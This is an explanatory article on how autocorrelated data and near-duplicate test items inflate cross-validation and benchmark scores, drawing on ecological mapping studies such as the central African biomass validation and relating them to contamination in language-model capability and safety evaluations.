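# Autocorrelated test data and inflated scores in AI capability and safety evaluations

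## What a test score estimates, and what goes wrong when data resemble each other

Researchers judge a machine-learning model by its score on a test, a set of examples with known answers that the model ideally did not learn from. The score is meant to predict how the model will do on new cases. That prediction depends on how the test examples relate to the training examples and to one another. It can go wrong when the data are autocorrelated, meaning that observations close in space, time or origin tend to have similar values. Ecologists encountered this problem in maps of forests and wildlife, where neighbouring sites are much alike, and developed ways of dividing data to account for it. Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may have a similar structure, since a test question can have near copies in the training data or elsewhere in the same test.

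### Training data, test data and the random split

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match the answers in the training data. A flexible enough model can do this by memorizing the answers, so its accuracy on the training data is poor evidence of its accuracy on other data. Analysts therefore usually hold some data back for testing. In a random split, the analyst randomly assigns each observation to a training set or a test set, fits the model to the training set and scores it on the test set.

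A single random split leaves part of the data unused for training, and its result depends on which observations land in the test set. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the n observations into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, and scores it on the fold left out. This is repeated until each fold has been the test set once. The error estimate is the average (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, where eᵢ is the error on observation i from the model that did not train on it.

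It is not obvious what this average estimates. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, start from the error a user would care about: the expected error on a new data point drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. They prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. They also show that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow, because every observation is used for both training and testing, which correlates the errors in different folds. In one simulation, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. These problems arise even when the data points are independent. When they are not, the points in a held-out fold are also no longer independent of the training data,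 as the definition of the error requires.

Independence matters because a test score is meant to estimate performance on a larger population of cases, called the score's *intended use*. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, describes this in terms of survey sampling. The target population D might be every location on a map that people will consult, and the model has some accuracy A(D) over all of it. Nobody can check every location, so the evaluator computes accuracy on a sample and uses the result to estimate A(D). If the evaluator collects the sample independently of training, and every member of D has a known, positive chance of selection, then the estimate is sound for any model, wherever its training data came from. Most evaluators have no such sample and use whatever data already exist.

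### Language models and their tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns general information and the patterns of language from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine it on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reward it for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or mathematical results that a program can verify. They typically alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specifications, so scores from these intermediate tests can influence the final model.

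The standard test is a benchmark, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. For GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is exact agreement with the correct answer. The problems are in effect a sample from a much larger set that somebody could have written, but benchmark samples are seldom random. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to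 compare results.

The makers of GSM8K divided their data into 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions, by the count of Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) in *GSM-Symbolic*. But that split keeps test questions out of training only when people use the dataset as intended. If someone posts the test questions on a web page, a developer's crawler can collect that page along with the others. Bean and colleagues also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones. And part of the training text now comes from other models, which may have trained on the questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

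So nobody cleanly splits all this material into training and test data. Developers do decontaminate their training data by filtering out matches with test items, but this falls well short of a strict, verified separation. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), nobody has ever tried such a separation for language models. Outsiders can rarely check how far short decontamination falls, because most leading developers disclose little about their training data.

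Anthropic's document also shows that "testing a model" covers three rather different activities:

- Capability tests measure what the model can do. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems from actively maintained code repositories, Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%.
- Safety tests of behaviour measure what the model does when the choice matters, for instance whether it refuses a harmful request and whether it answers a harmless one on a sensitive topic.
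- Classifier tests concern a separate screening system that flags dangerous exchanges so that the product can block them. Anthropic reports its recall, the share of harmful examples that the system flags.

A team building a screening classifier often splits one labelled dataset at random into a training part and a test part, much as an ecologist would. For a capability benchmark, the training part is the model's whole training corpus, and for a safety test it includes any requests the developer used in post-training to teach the model to refuse.

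### Resemblance in a forest and in a set of sums

Suppose foresters measure the height of the tree canopy at several hundred plots. Two plots a hundred metres apart share soil, rainfall and often the age of the trees, so if the canopy is 30 metres high in one, it is probably about 30 metres high in the other. The autocorrelation function measures this similarity. For two locations, it is the expected product of the heights' deviations from their averages, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is typically close to 1 for near neighbours and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. A random split puts plots from the same stand of trees in both the training and test data, so most test plots have a training plot nearby. A model can then score well by reproducing the nearby plot's height, without having learned how soil and climate affect trees. Ecologists have measured the size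 of this error in African forests.

The counterpart in text is the near-duplicate, an item so similar to another that solving one largely solves the other. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contains a template about remoras, small fish that attach themselves to larger animals. In one version, Benny sees a 10-foot shark carrying two 6-inch remoras, and the question is what percentage of the shark's length the remoras make up together. They total 1 foot, so the answer is 10%. In another, Avery sees a 20-foot whale carrying four 12-inch remoras, which total 4 feet, so the answer is 20%. The template's ten names, three animals and ranges of numbers allow up to 90,000 combinations but only five possible answers.

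A near-duplicate can pose the same underlying task in different words, so a search for matching text misses it. Spiesberger and colleagues found one of these semantic duplicates for a programming question about flattening a list that contains other lists. The solutions in the benchmark and the training data use different code, but a programmer who has worked out either one knows how to solve the problem.

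Test questions can also resemble each other to different degrees. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, which made 50 tests. They changed the names and numbers but not the reasoning steps. The accuracy of Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, still differed by more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst tests. So success on one version of a question makes success on another more likely but does not guarantee it.

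### A ten-item example

A test score is biased when test items are near-duplicates of training data. Near-duplicates within the test set instead make the score less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated items, and they give large groups of similar items too much weight.

Suppose a ten-item arithmetic test has five items from the remora template and five that are unrelated to it and to each other. The model has a 60% chance of solving any kind of problem, including the remora problem, if it is unlike the model's training data. For simplicity, suppose also that the model solves either all five remora items or none, and that it always solves an item with a near-duplicate in training. The table compares this test with one made of ten unrelated items. The standard deviation is the typical distance between the score on one test and the expected score.

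| Test items | Near-duplicates in training | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated | None | 60% | 15.5 points |
| Five remora, five unrelated | None | 60% | 26.8 points |
| Ten unrelated | For three items | 72% | 13.0 points |
| Five remora, five unrelated | For three of the unrelated items | 72% | 25.5 points |

If three in ten test items are familiar from training and the model answers all of them correctly, its expected score rises from 60% to 72%, since (3 × 100% + 7 × 60%)/10 = 72%. A longer test with the same share of familiar items would not correct this. With 1,000 items unrelated to one another, 300 of them familiar, the standard deviation shrinks to about 1.3 points, but the expected score is still 72%.

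Resemblance among the test items doesn't change the expected score, but it triples the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Statisticians call this factor, here 3, the design effect. The ten items estimate the score about as precisely as 3.3 independent items would, so their effective sample size is about 3.3. That is lower than the number of distinct problems, six, because one of them counts five times. A model that fails the remora problem and solves four of the other five scores 40%, while a model that solves the remora problem and the same four scores 90%. If each distinct problem counted once, the scores would be 67% and 83%.

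The two kinds of damage can also compound. Adding a near-duplicate of one unrelated item to the training data raises the expected score from 60% to 64%. If the near-duplicate is of a remora item instead, the expected score rises to 80% on the assumptions above, because that one training document reveals the answers to half the test.

### When a score is inflated

Whether 60% or 72% is the better estimate of the model's ability depends on what the score is for. For a tutoring service whose pupils type in stock textbook exercises, three in ten of which have near-duplicates in the training data, 72% is the right figure. For a researcher who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems, 72% is 12 points too high. "Inflated" therefore always means higher than the score the model would get in a named intended use.

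Mapping specialists have argued over much the same point. Spatial cross-validation keeps whole areas out of training. Rolf contrasts the claim that this is essential to avoid overoptimism with the claim that it has no theoretical basis for assessing a map's accuracy. These claims can both be true, because the first is about models that others will apply to new regions and the second is about the accuracy of one map over the area it covers. When the goal is to assess that one map, holding out whole areas can make the model look worse than it is.

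Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) include the same condition in their classification of data leakage, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They use "leakage" to mean a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answers. The relationship arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data, and it is absent from the population the scientific claim is about. They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups.

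| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Scoring the model on its own training data |
| | Joint pre-processing | Adding copies of rare cases before the split |
| | Joint feature selection | Choosing input variables by their performance on all the data |
| | Duplicates | The same record in both parts |
| Illegitimate inputs | (no subtypes) | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
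| Test data not from the population of interest | Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| | Dependence between training and test data | Samples from one patient in both parts |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of an autism test |

Dependence between training and test data counts as leakage, they write, "unless the scientific claim is about a distribution that has the same dependence structure". In their example, from the study of diseased tissue, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on further samples from patients already in the training set. The test would have been fair if the claim had been about further samples from those same patients.

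In this scheme, word-for-word copies of test questions count as duplicates, while reworded copies and items from a shared template fit better under dependence. The scheme rightly omits resemblance that exists only among the test items, because it does not raise the expected score. Such resemblance becomes sampling bias only if the test contains a larger share of one kind of problem than the intended use does.

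The errors in the table are common, and correcting them can overturn a finding. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and regard the count as a lower bound. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, though it also includes some other pitfalls. When they corrected the leakage in published predictions of civil war, complex models no longer did substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

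Dependence is among the harder problems to deal with in data, because the analyst may not know which observations depend on which. A forester can use the coordinates of each plot to work out how far apart plots are, but text has no coordinates, so an analyst must choose how to measure distance before estimating how far a test question is from the training data.

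## How nearby training points raise a random-split score in ecology

An ecologist who has each plot's coordinates can work out how well a model could score from nearness alone, and check the answer by removing the nearby training data.

### Predicting a plot from one neighbour

Suppose the foresters in the earlier example know the mean μ and variance σ² of canopy height across a whole forest. They have measured one training plot at distance h from the test plot, and they know nothing about soil, rainfall or the age of the trees. Canopy heights at two plots a distance h apart have correlation ρ(h), or ρ for short.

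Let Z₁ be the height at the training plot. A sensible prediction for the test plot starts at the average and moves some fraction λ of the way toward the neighbour's height, which gives μ + λ(Z₁ − μ). Smith, in *Simple Spatial Prediction Models*, finds the best λ by minimizing the expected squared error. When both plots have the same variance, that error is

σ²(1 − 2λρ + λ²) = σ²[(λ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ²].

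Only the term (λ − ρ)² depends on λ, and it is zero when λ = ρ. So the best prediction lies a fraction ρ of the way from the average height to the neighbour's height, and its expected squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²). If the average height is 25 metres, the neighbour's is 30 metres and ρ is 0.9, the prediction is 29.5 metres.

The usual score for such predictions is R², the share of the variance that they account for. It equals 1 minus the expected squared error divided by σ², so always predicting the average earns an R² of 0. For the one-neighbour prediction,

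R² = 1 − (1 − ρ²) = ρ(h)².

A common model of how resemblance fades with distance is ρ(h) = exp(−h/r), where a larger r means slower fading. R² is then exp(−2h/r), and the table gives its value at three distances. The last column adds a second training plot at the same distance on the opposite side. With both plots, the general formula in a handout from the University of Texas (2026) reduces to R² = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²).

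| Distance h/r | Correlation ρ | R² from one neighbour | R² from two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Geostatisticians call this method kriging, after D. G. Krige, a South African mining engineer who pioneered statistical ore sampling in the early 1950s. It works well for filling gaps between measurements, but its derivation doesn't include any cause of tree height. A forester can account for 82% of the variance in tree height using one measured plot a tenth of r away, but almost none using a plot three times r away.

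Most machine-learning models in ecology use predictors such as temperature and rainfall rather than using the values at neighbouring sites directly. These predictors also vary smoothly from place to place. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lizard that spread gradually through an archipelago from a single source. Nearby islands have similar lizard populations because of that history, and they also have similar climates. A model of the lizard's distribution would use climate to predict where it lives even if climate made no difference to the animal, because climate indicates location.

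### The semivariogram and its range

How near is too near depends on how fast the correlation fades, which the analyst has to estimate from the data. The standard tool is the semivariogram. Smith, in *Variograms*, defines it (under the shorter name "variogram") as half the expected squared difference between the values at two locations s and v that are a distance h apart:

γ(h) = ½E[(Z(s) − Z(v))²] = σ²(1 − ρ(h)).

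To estimate it, an analyst takes all pairs of plots about 10 kilometres apart, say between 9 and 11, averages the squared differences in their heights and halves the result. Repeating this for other distances gives a curve. The curve is typically low at short distances, where plots are alike, and rises until it levels off at σ², known as the sill. The distance at which it levels off is the range. Plots farther apart than the range have essentially uncorrelated values, so knowing one does not help predict the other. The exponential model never quite reaches its sill, so its range is by convention the distance at which the curve has risen 95% of the way, which is about 3r (the last row of the table).

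Many semivariograms start above zero because even adjacent measurements differ, through measurement error or very local variation. This initial jump is called the nugget, and it limits how well a neighbour's value can predict a point. If the nugget is a quarter of the sill, the correlation with even the closest possible neighbour is only 0.75, and R² from that neighbour cannot exceed 0.56.

### A biomass map of central Africa

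The best-known demonstration on real data began with two maps that estimated how much carbon tropical forests hold. Both were based on models with good validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, suspected that the validation was at fault and repeated the general approach with much better field data.

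Their data came from inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, in which foresters measured 11.8 million trees on more than 190,000 plots. The researchers calculated each plot's above-ground biomass in tonnes per hectare, then averaged the plots within each one-kilometre square, which they call a pixel. They excluded pixels with too few plots, incomplete forest cover, or recent clearing or fire, which left 28,225.

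They then trained a random forest to predict a pixel's biomass from 36 variables. Nine described the light that the vegetation reflects, measured by the MODIS satellite instruments, and 27 described climate, terrain and soil. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training pixels into small groups using a series of thresholds, such as whether a pixel gets more than 1,700 millimetres of rain a year. For a new pixel, the tree predicts the average biomass of the group that the pixel falls into.

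In the semivariograms, biomass was spatially correlated up to about 120 kilometres, and the predictors up to roughly 250 to 500 kilometres. The inventoried pixels lie in dense clusters, with large unsampled areas between them. In random ten-fold validation, each sampled neighbour of a test pixel has about a 90% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that a test pixel with four such neighbours has none of them in the training data is only about 1 in 10,000.

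Ploton and colleagues compared this with spatial folds, a form of blocked validation. They grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, none more than 150 kilometres across, and held out one cluster at a time. They also calculated the error of a null model, which always predicts the average biomass in the training data.

| Validation | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) | Error as share of mean biomass |
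|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 | 19% |
| Spatial, 44 folds | 0.14 | 77.5 | 26% |
| Null model | – | 82 | 27.7% |

Under the random split, the model explains more than half of the variation in biomass and is off by less than a fifth. With whole clusters held out, its error is only about 5% smaller than that of a model with no predictors. The random-split score is fair for a pixel in the middle of an inventoried concession. But such a map is meant to fill in the places where nobody has measured the trees, and many of those are far from any plot.

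### Removing the neighbours by distance

Spatial folds give a single score for a mixture of distances. A pixel in the middle of a held-out cluster may be far from all training data, while one at the edge may have a training pixel next door in the adjacent cluster. To separate the distances, Ploton and colleagues used buffered leave-one-out validation, which tests one pixel at a time and removes all training pixels within a set radius of it. They proceeded as follows:

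1. Choose a test pixel at random.
2. Remove every training pixel within 150 kilometres, the largest radius in the experiment, and check that the test pixel's predictor values still fall within the range of the remaining training data. If they do not, discard the test pixel and draw another.
3. For each of 16 radii, from 0 to 150 kilometres in steps of 10, remove the training pixels within that radius, train a new model on the rest and predict the biomass of the test pixel.
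4. Do this for 100 test pixels, which takes 1,600 training runs, and calculate R² and the typical error at each radius.
5. Repeat the whole procedure ten times and average the results.

With no buffer, R² was 0.50, close to the result of the random split. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was about 50 kilometres away, and it was practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. At that distance the model's typical error was the same as the null model's. The researchers then used this curve to draw a second map, which shows the expected R² at each location based on its distance to the nearest inventoried pixel.

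The decline roughly follows the one-neighbour formula, although the observed curve starts much lower. If biomass had an exponential correlation with a range of 120 kilometres, r would be about 40 kilometres, and one neighbour would give an R² of 0.95 at a distance of 1 kilometre and 0.08 at 50 kilometres. The observed curve probably starts lower because of a sizeable nugget, since the biomass estimate for a single plot had an average error of about 15%. At 50 kilometres the observed R² is somewhat higher than the formula gives, as expected, because the model was trained on many pixels beyond the buffer.

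When an analyst removes training data around a test point, the nearest remaining data are farther away, and the model also has less data to learn from. The remaining data may no longer include conditions like those at the test point, so that the model has to extrapolate. The check in step 2 reduces this last problem, but it considers the range of the predictors and not every combination of their values.

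Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, tested that second explanation on Finnish data on soil and on ground damage from forest harvesters. When a fold contains several test points, their procedure removes every training point within the radius of any of them. As a control, they removed the same number of training points at random. Accuracy barely changed in the control, but it dropped sharply when they removed the nearby points. In the harvester data, the two results differed by up to about 40%. So losing neighbours matters far more than losing data. Some specialists object, however, that buffers make a model look worse than it will be in use.

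### Recognizing the place

The buffer experiment shows that the African model depended on nearby training pixels, but it doesn't explain how the model could use them without coordinates among its predictors. Ploton and colleagues ran two further tests to find out.

First, they trained a random forest on latitude and longitude alone. It did about as well as the model with 36 predictors, and as the buffer grew, its R² fell in much the same way. This model had no data on rainfall, soil or canopy colour, so it could only reproduce the biomass of the surrounding area.

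Then they used the 36 predictors to estimate each pixel's coordinates instead of its biomass. After training on only 500 pixels, the model located the others with a typical error of about 25 kilometres, well within the 120 kilometres over which biomass values are correlated. A pixel's combination of rainfall, temperature, elevation and reflected light therefore shows roughly where it is. When the decision trees of a random forest sort pixels by these variables, a test pixel tends to land in a group with training pixels from the same district, and the model predicts their average biomass.

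Neither test would be conclusive without the buffers. If rainfall did determine biomass, a model given only coordinates could still score well inside the sampled area, because rainfall depends on location. But that relationship should also hold 100 kilometres away. At that distance, the model with all 36 predictors did no better than the null model, so it had learned to identify locations rather than what determines biomass.

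This result applies to one set of predictors. The satellite data were ten-year averages, which leave out seasonal changes in the canopy, and Ploton and colleagues accept that other uses of the same instruments might do better. They argue that the two earlier carbon maps are probably no better than kriging between the measured points would have been, not that the maps are wrong. They could not prove this because the mapmakers had not released the necessary data.

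### Why the residuals looked clean

Ecologists routinely checked a model's residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted values, for spatial patterns, and the African model passed this check. If a model omits a cause that varies from place to place, it will tend to predict too low throughout one district and too high throughout another, so nearby residuals will resemble each other. An analyst can detect this with a semivariogram of the residuals, which should be flat if no spatial pattern remains.

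Under random ten-fold validation, the random forest's residuals showed no spatial correlation because its predictions captured the spatial pattern. Where some unmeasured cause made a whole district's forest unusually heavy, the training pixels from that district were heavy too, so the model predicted heavy forest for the test pixels there. The residuals contained only the variation that neighbouring pixels did not share.

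An analyst would therefore see a flat semivariogram both from a model that captured every cause of biomass and from one that captured none but could infer location from its predictors. As Roberts and colleagues point out, a non-causal predictor that accounts for the spatial pattern hides the structure that the check is meant to detect. They recommend blocked validation wherever the data have such structure, even if the residuals look independent. Statistical corrections that work on the residuals have the same limitation, because they can fix a model's error bars only if the residuals still contain the pattern.

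### From leaf bags to buffers

The idea that neighbouring observations are not fully independent evidence is much older than machine learning. In Sridhar's (2020) interview *Revisiting Legendre 1993*, the ecologist Pierre Legendre traces the first description of spatial autocorrelation to Francis Galton in 1889. Ecologists first treated it as a problem because it can make results seem more certain than they are. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of 1 metre in a lake than at 10 metres. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth, and a statistical test finds a significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but almost no evidence that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might have differed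 just as much.

Hurlbert called this mistake pseudoreplication. He found it in 27% of 176 published field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. The leaf bags correspond to near-duplicates within a test set. Ploton and colleagues later applied the word to test data that lie close to training data, arguing that a test pixel within the autocorrelation range of the training data is a pseudoreplicate of that data and not a new observation.

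Legendre published his own paper in *Ecology* in 1993, having become interested in the subject through a study of 173 lakes in northern Québec, where differences between fish communities followed the region's glacial history. He argued that ecologists should study spatial correlation for its own sake, though most had regarded it as a nuisance. He also proposed that it can arise either from the environment, as when neighbouring sites share a climate, or from the organisms themselves, for instance when they spread only short distances. Which cause is at work matters less for validation than for explaining nature, because a test plot resembles its neighbour in either case.

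Research on past climates extended the concern about autocorrelation from uncertain estimates to inflated model scores. Scientists estimate ancient sea temperatures from the fossil shells of foraminifera, tiny single-celled organisms, using models trained on modern samples from places where the temperature is known. *The secret assumption of transfer functions* (Telford and Birks, 2005) compared several such models. In cross-validation on North Atlantic samples, two flexible methods, a neural network and the modern analogue technique, outperformed simpler ones. The modern analogue technique looks for the modern samples most similar to a fossil one. The advantage of both methods disappeared when Telford and Birks tested the models on the South Atlantic. The modern analogue technique had also left little spatial pattern in its residuals, whereas the simpler models had left a clear one. Telford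 and Birks concluded that the technique had picked up spatial patterns unrelated to temperature. Ploton and colleagues reached much the same diagnosis for African forests fifteen years later.

Telford and Birks also showed by simulation that a model can get a high R² from an autocorrelated environment where researchers had commonly assumed a value near zero. *Evaluation of transfer functions in spatially structured environments* (2009) turned this finding into a significance test, which compares a model's score with the scores that models achieve on simulated environments that have spatial structure but no other relation to the organisms. Some models published shortly before the paper failed the test and had no predictive power. The paper also introduced a more robust form of cross-validation, which Roberts and colleagues list among the first to put buffers around test points.

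*Spatial leave-one-out cross-validation for variable selection in the presence of spatial autocorrelation* (Le Rest, Monestiez, Chadoeuf and colleagues, 2014) used buffers to decide which predictors belong in a model. A standard criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra variables, too often picked predictors with strong spatial patterns. Buffered validation did not have this bias. The buffer was as wide as the range of spatial correlation in the residuals, which suits models whose residuals are spatially correlated. For the African random forest, the same rule would have given almost no buffer.

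Large mapping projects still commonly used random splits. One team mapped soil nematodes, which are tiny worms, across the globe using 73 predictors, and took an R² of 0.86 in random ten-fold validation as a sign of strong predictive power. Ploton and colleagues trained a model on the same data using only the coordinates as predictors, and it reached an R² of 0.8.

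## Choosing blocks and matching them to the intended use

Observations can resemble each other for reasons other than being close together on a map. An ecologist who doesn't split the data at random has to decide what kind of group to hold out and how large the groups should be. These decisions can change a score a great deal, and specialists still disagree about how to make them.

### What to hold out together

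Roberts and colleagues distinguish four kinds of structure in ecological data: time, space, group membership and evolutionary relatedness. Each has a corresponding kind of block. They also discuss blocks of data with similar predictor values, such as all the warmest sites.

| Observations that resemble each other | Block to hold out | Use that the block imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Antelope counts in successive years | A run of years | Predicting another period |
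| Forest plots in one district | An area | Mapping a district without plots |
| Movements of hyenas in one clan | The clan | Predicting the movements of another clan |
| Drought tolerance of related trees | A branch of the evolutionary tree | Predicting tolerance in another branch |
| Sites with a similar climate | A range of climates | Predicting under a climate new to the model |

Just as the African random forest used climate to identify the district, a model of hyena movements can use tree cover to identify the clan, because clans that avoid each other end up among different mixes of trees. Blocks of predictor values test how well a model predicts under conditions outside its training data. They do not prevent it from identifying the district or clan, because a warm site and a cool site in different blocks may be side by side.

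The right block depends on where people will use the model. If a researcher only wants to fill gaps in the records of animals that already carry transmitters, a random split is fair, because the missing positions also lie close to known ones. To test how well the model predicts the behaviour of other animals, the researcher has to keep all the data from some animals out of training.

Roberts and colleagues show the difference with 43 female elk tracked by satellite in Alberta. Their model predicted how strongly elk favour a place, given its environment, and they scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and observed use. When they split each elk's positions evenly across five folds, the model seemed outstanding. When they kept all of an elk's positions in one fold, the correlation was clearly lower on average and varied much more between folds. The model already had a separate term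 for each animal, a standard correction for repeated measurements, but this did not prevent the inflated score. In a third version, they also made sure that elk in different folds had home ranges that did not overlap. The scores fell no further, so sharing a neighbourhood with a training animal had given no extra advantage, and the individual was the right block for these elk.

Researchers often compare several models by cross-validation and keep the best one, so the choice of blocks also affects which model they select. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a curve with three parameters, plus random deviations that were similar in closely related species. They compared eight curves of increasing complexity and repeated the simulation and comparison 100 times. Random cross-validation was among the worst selection methods, which found the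 right form in only 12–18% of runs and more often picked a curve that was too complex. An extra bend that follows the deviations of some training species can also improve predictions for their relatives in the test set, so it looks like a real improvement.

A regression that accounts for relatedness found the right form in 60% of runs, and blocked validation also did well. But the regression underestimated its prediction error. Blocks and sufficiently wide buffers on the evolutionary tree gave estimates closer to the truth, though the largest blocks and buffers gave slightly too pessimistic estimates.

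### How large a block should be

Roberts and colleagues recommend starting from the range of autocorrelation in the raw data when choosing a block size. They treat the range in the residuals as a minimum, because a model that has learned to identify places leaves little autocorrelation in them.

To test block sizes against a known answer, they simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of a simulated species depended in complicated ways on four environmental variables that varied smoothly across the grid. All the landscapes followed the same rules, so they could train a random forest on one landscape and measure its real error on the other 99. A random split within the training landscape gave an error estimate that was much too low. Blocks and buffers came much closer to the real error. The residuals were correlated over about 10 cells, and a buffer of 10 cells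 was enough, but blocks had to be substantially wider.

Blocking alone can leave many test cells close to training data. In a block of 10 by 10 cells, 36 of the 100 cells lie on the edge, beside possible training cells, and even the central cells are only five cells from the outside. A block has to be about 20 cells wide before its centre is 10 cells from the nearest training data. A 10-cell buffer guarantees that distance for every test cell.

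Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) extended the same simulation in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* and reached a different conclusion about buffers. They counted how often each method's estimate fell within the middle 90% of the real errors. The best settings, which combined a held-out block or cluster with a buffer around it, met this standard in about 60% of runs, compared with 2% for random cross-validation and at most 7% for buffers around single test cells.

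Part of the disagreement may come from how the errors were averaged. Mahoney and colleagues appear to calculate the root-mean-square error in each fold and then average over folds. When a fold holds a single cell, its root-mean-square error is the absolute error. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of absolute errors is about 20% below the root-mean-square error of the same predictions. Correcting for this would raise their best single-cell estimate from 0.52 to about 0.66, compared with a real error of 0.72. The corrected estimate would be within the range they counted as a success.

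Very large blocks, like very wide buffers, can force the model to extrapolate. Roberts and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this:

- Make each block its own fold, so that the model trains on as much of the data as possible.
- If that takes too much computation, spread the blocks of each fold over the map like the squares of a chessboard.
- Make blocks longer in the direction in which the correlation extends farther. A model without a key temperature variable, for example, may have residuals correlated over longer distances from north to south than from east to west.

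The data do not always determine a single correct block size, however. For the Douglas fir in western North America, Roberts and colleagues found almost no residual correlation beyond about 220 kilometres. Yet the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random site with the tree above a random site without it, kept falling well beyond that distance. They suspect that distant regions differ in ways the predictors do not capture, such as diseases, competing species and local genetic adaptation.

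Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, tested blocks of 200, 422 and 600 kilometres on distribution models of the field gentian, a small flowering plant, in Norway and Sweden. They chose these sizes because their predictors were autocorrelated up to about 422 kilometres. They compared the cross-validation scores with the models' performance on records from an earlier period. Scores from the 422-kilometre blocks and from blocks of similar environments agreed best with that performance, but the correlations were only about 0.5.

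### The case for sampling the map itself

If the score keeps falling as the blocks grow, an analyst can get almost any figure between the random-split score and zero by choosing the block size. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) argues that none of these figures is a map's accuracy.

Like Rolf, they treat accuracy as a matter of survey sampling. A finished map is a fixed list of predictions z̃ᵢ for N grid cells. Each cell also has a true value zᵢ, and the accuracy of the map is a summary of the N errors, for instance the root-mean-square error

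RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)²].

To estimate it, an evaluator can draw n cells at random, measure them and apply the same formula to the sample. The average squared error in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the average over the map, just as a random sample of voters gives an unbiased estimate of a party's support. Statisticians call this design-based inference because the randomness comes from the sampling design. Autocorrelation in the true values does not invalidate the estimate, because the evaluator selects each cell independently, even if two selected cells happen to be neighbours.

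Some sampled cells will lie beside training plots. They belong in the test because the map also contains such cells, and the sample includes them in the right proportion on average. If an evaluator removes them to make the test "independent", the sample no longer represents the map.

Wadoux and colleagues also object that spatial validation has two conflicting aims. Test points should be far enough from the training data to be independent of them, but not so far that the model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions. Places that are far apart usually have different conditions, so there may be no distance that achieves both. They reject the defence that spatial validation assesses a model and not a map, because its advocates have not said what validating a model means. They also point out that Ploton and colleagues reported the error of a biomass map.

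They illustrated the argument with an existing map of forest biomass in a 928 by 1,642 kilometre rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth, so they knew the right answer for every cell. In each of 500 repetitions they drew 500 cells as training data, trained a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared several estimates of its error with its actual error over the whole rectangle. They did this for three arrangements of the training cells: evenly spaced, randomly placed and clustered.

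Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training cells were evenly spaced or randomly placed. It was too optimistic when they were clustered, because each test cell had training cells nearby while most of the map did not. Spatial folds and buffered validation were too pessimistic for all three arrangements, and the bias was severe for buffered validation. A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates in all three cases.

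The buffer did so badly because it tested the model at distances from the training data that hardly ever occur on the map. A rough calculation puts the average distance from a point on the map to the nearest training cell at about 28 kilometres, given 500 randomly placed cells in that rectangle. The buffer removed everything within 350 kilometres, because biomass was autocorrelated up to nearly that distance.

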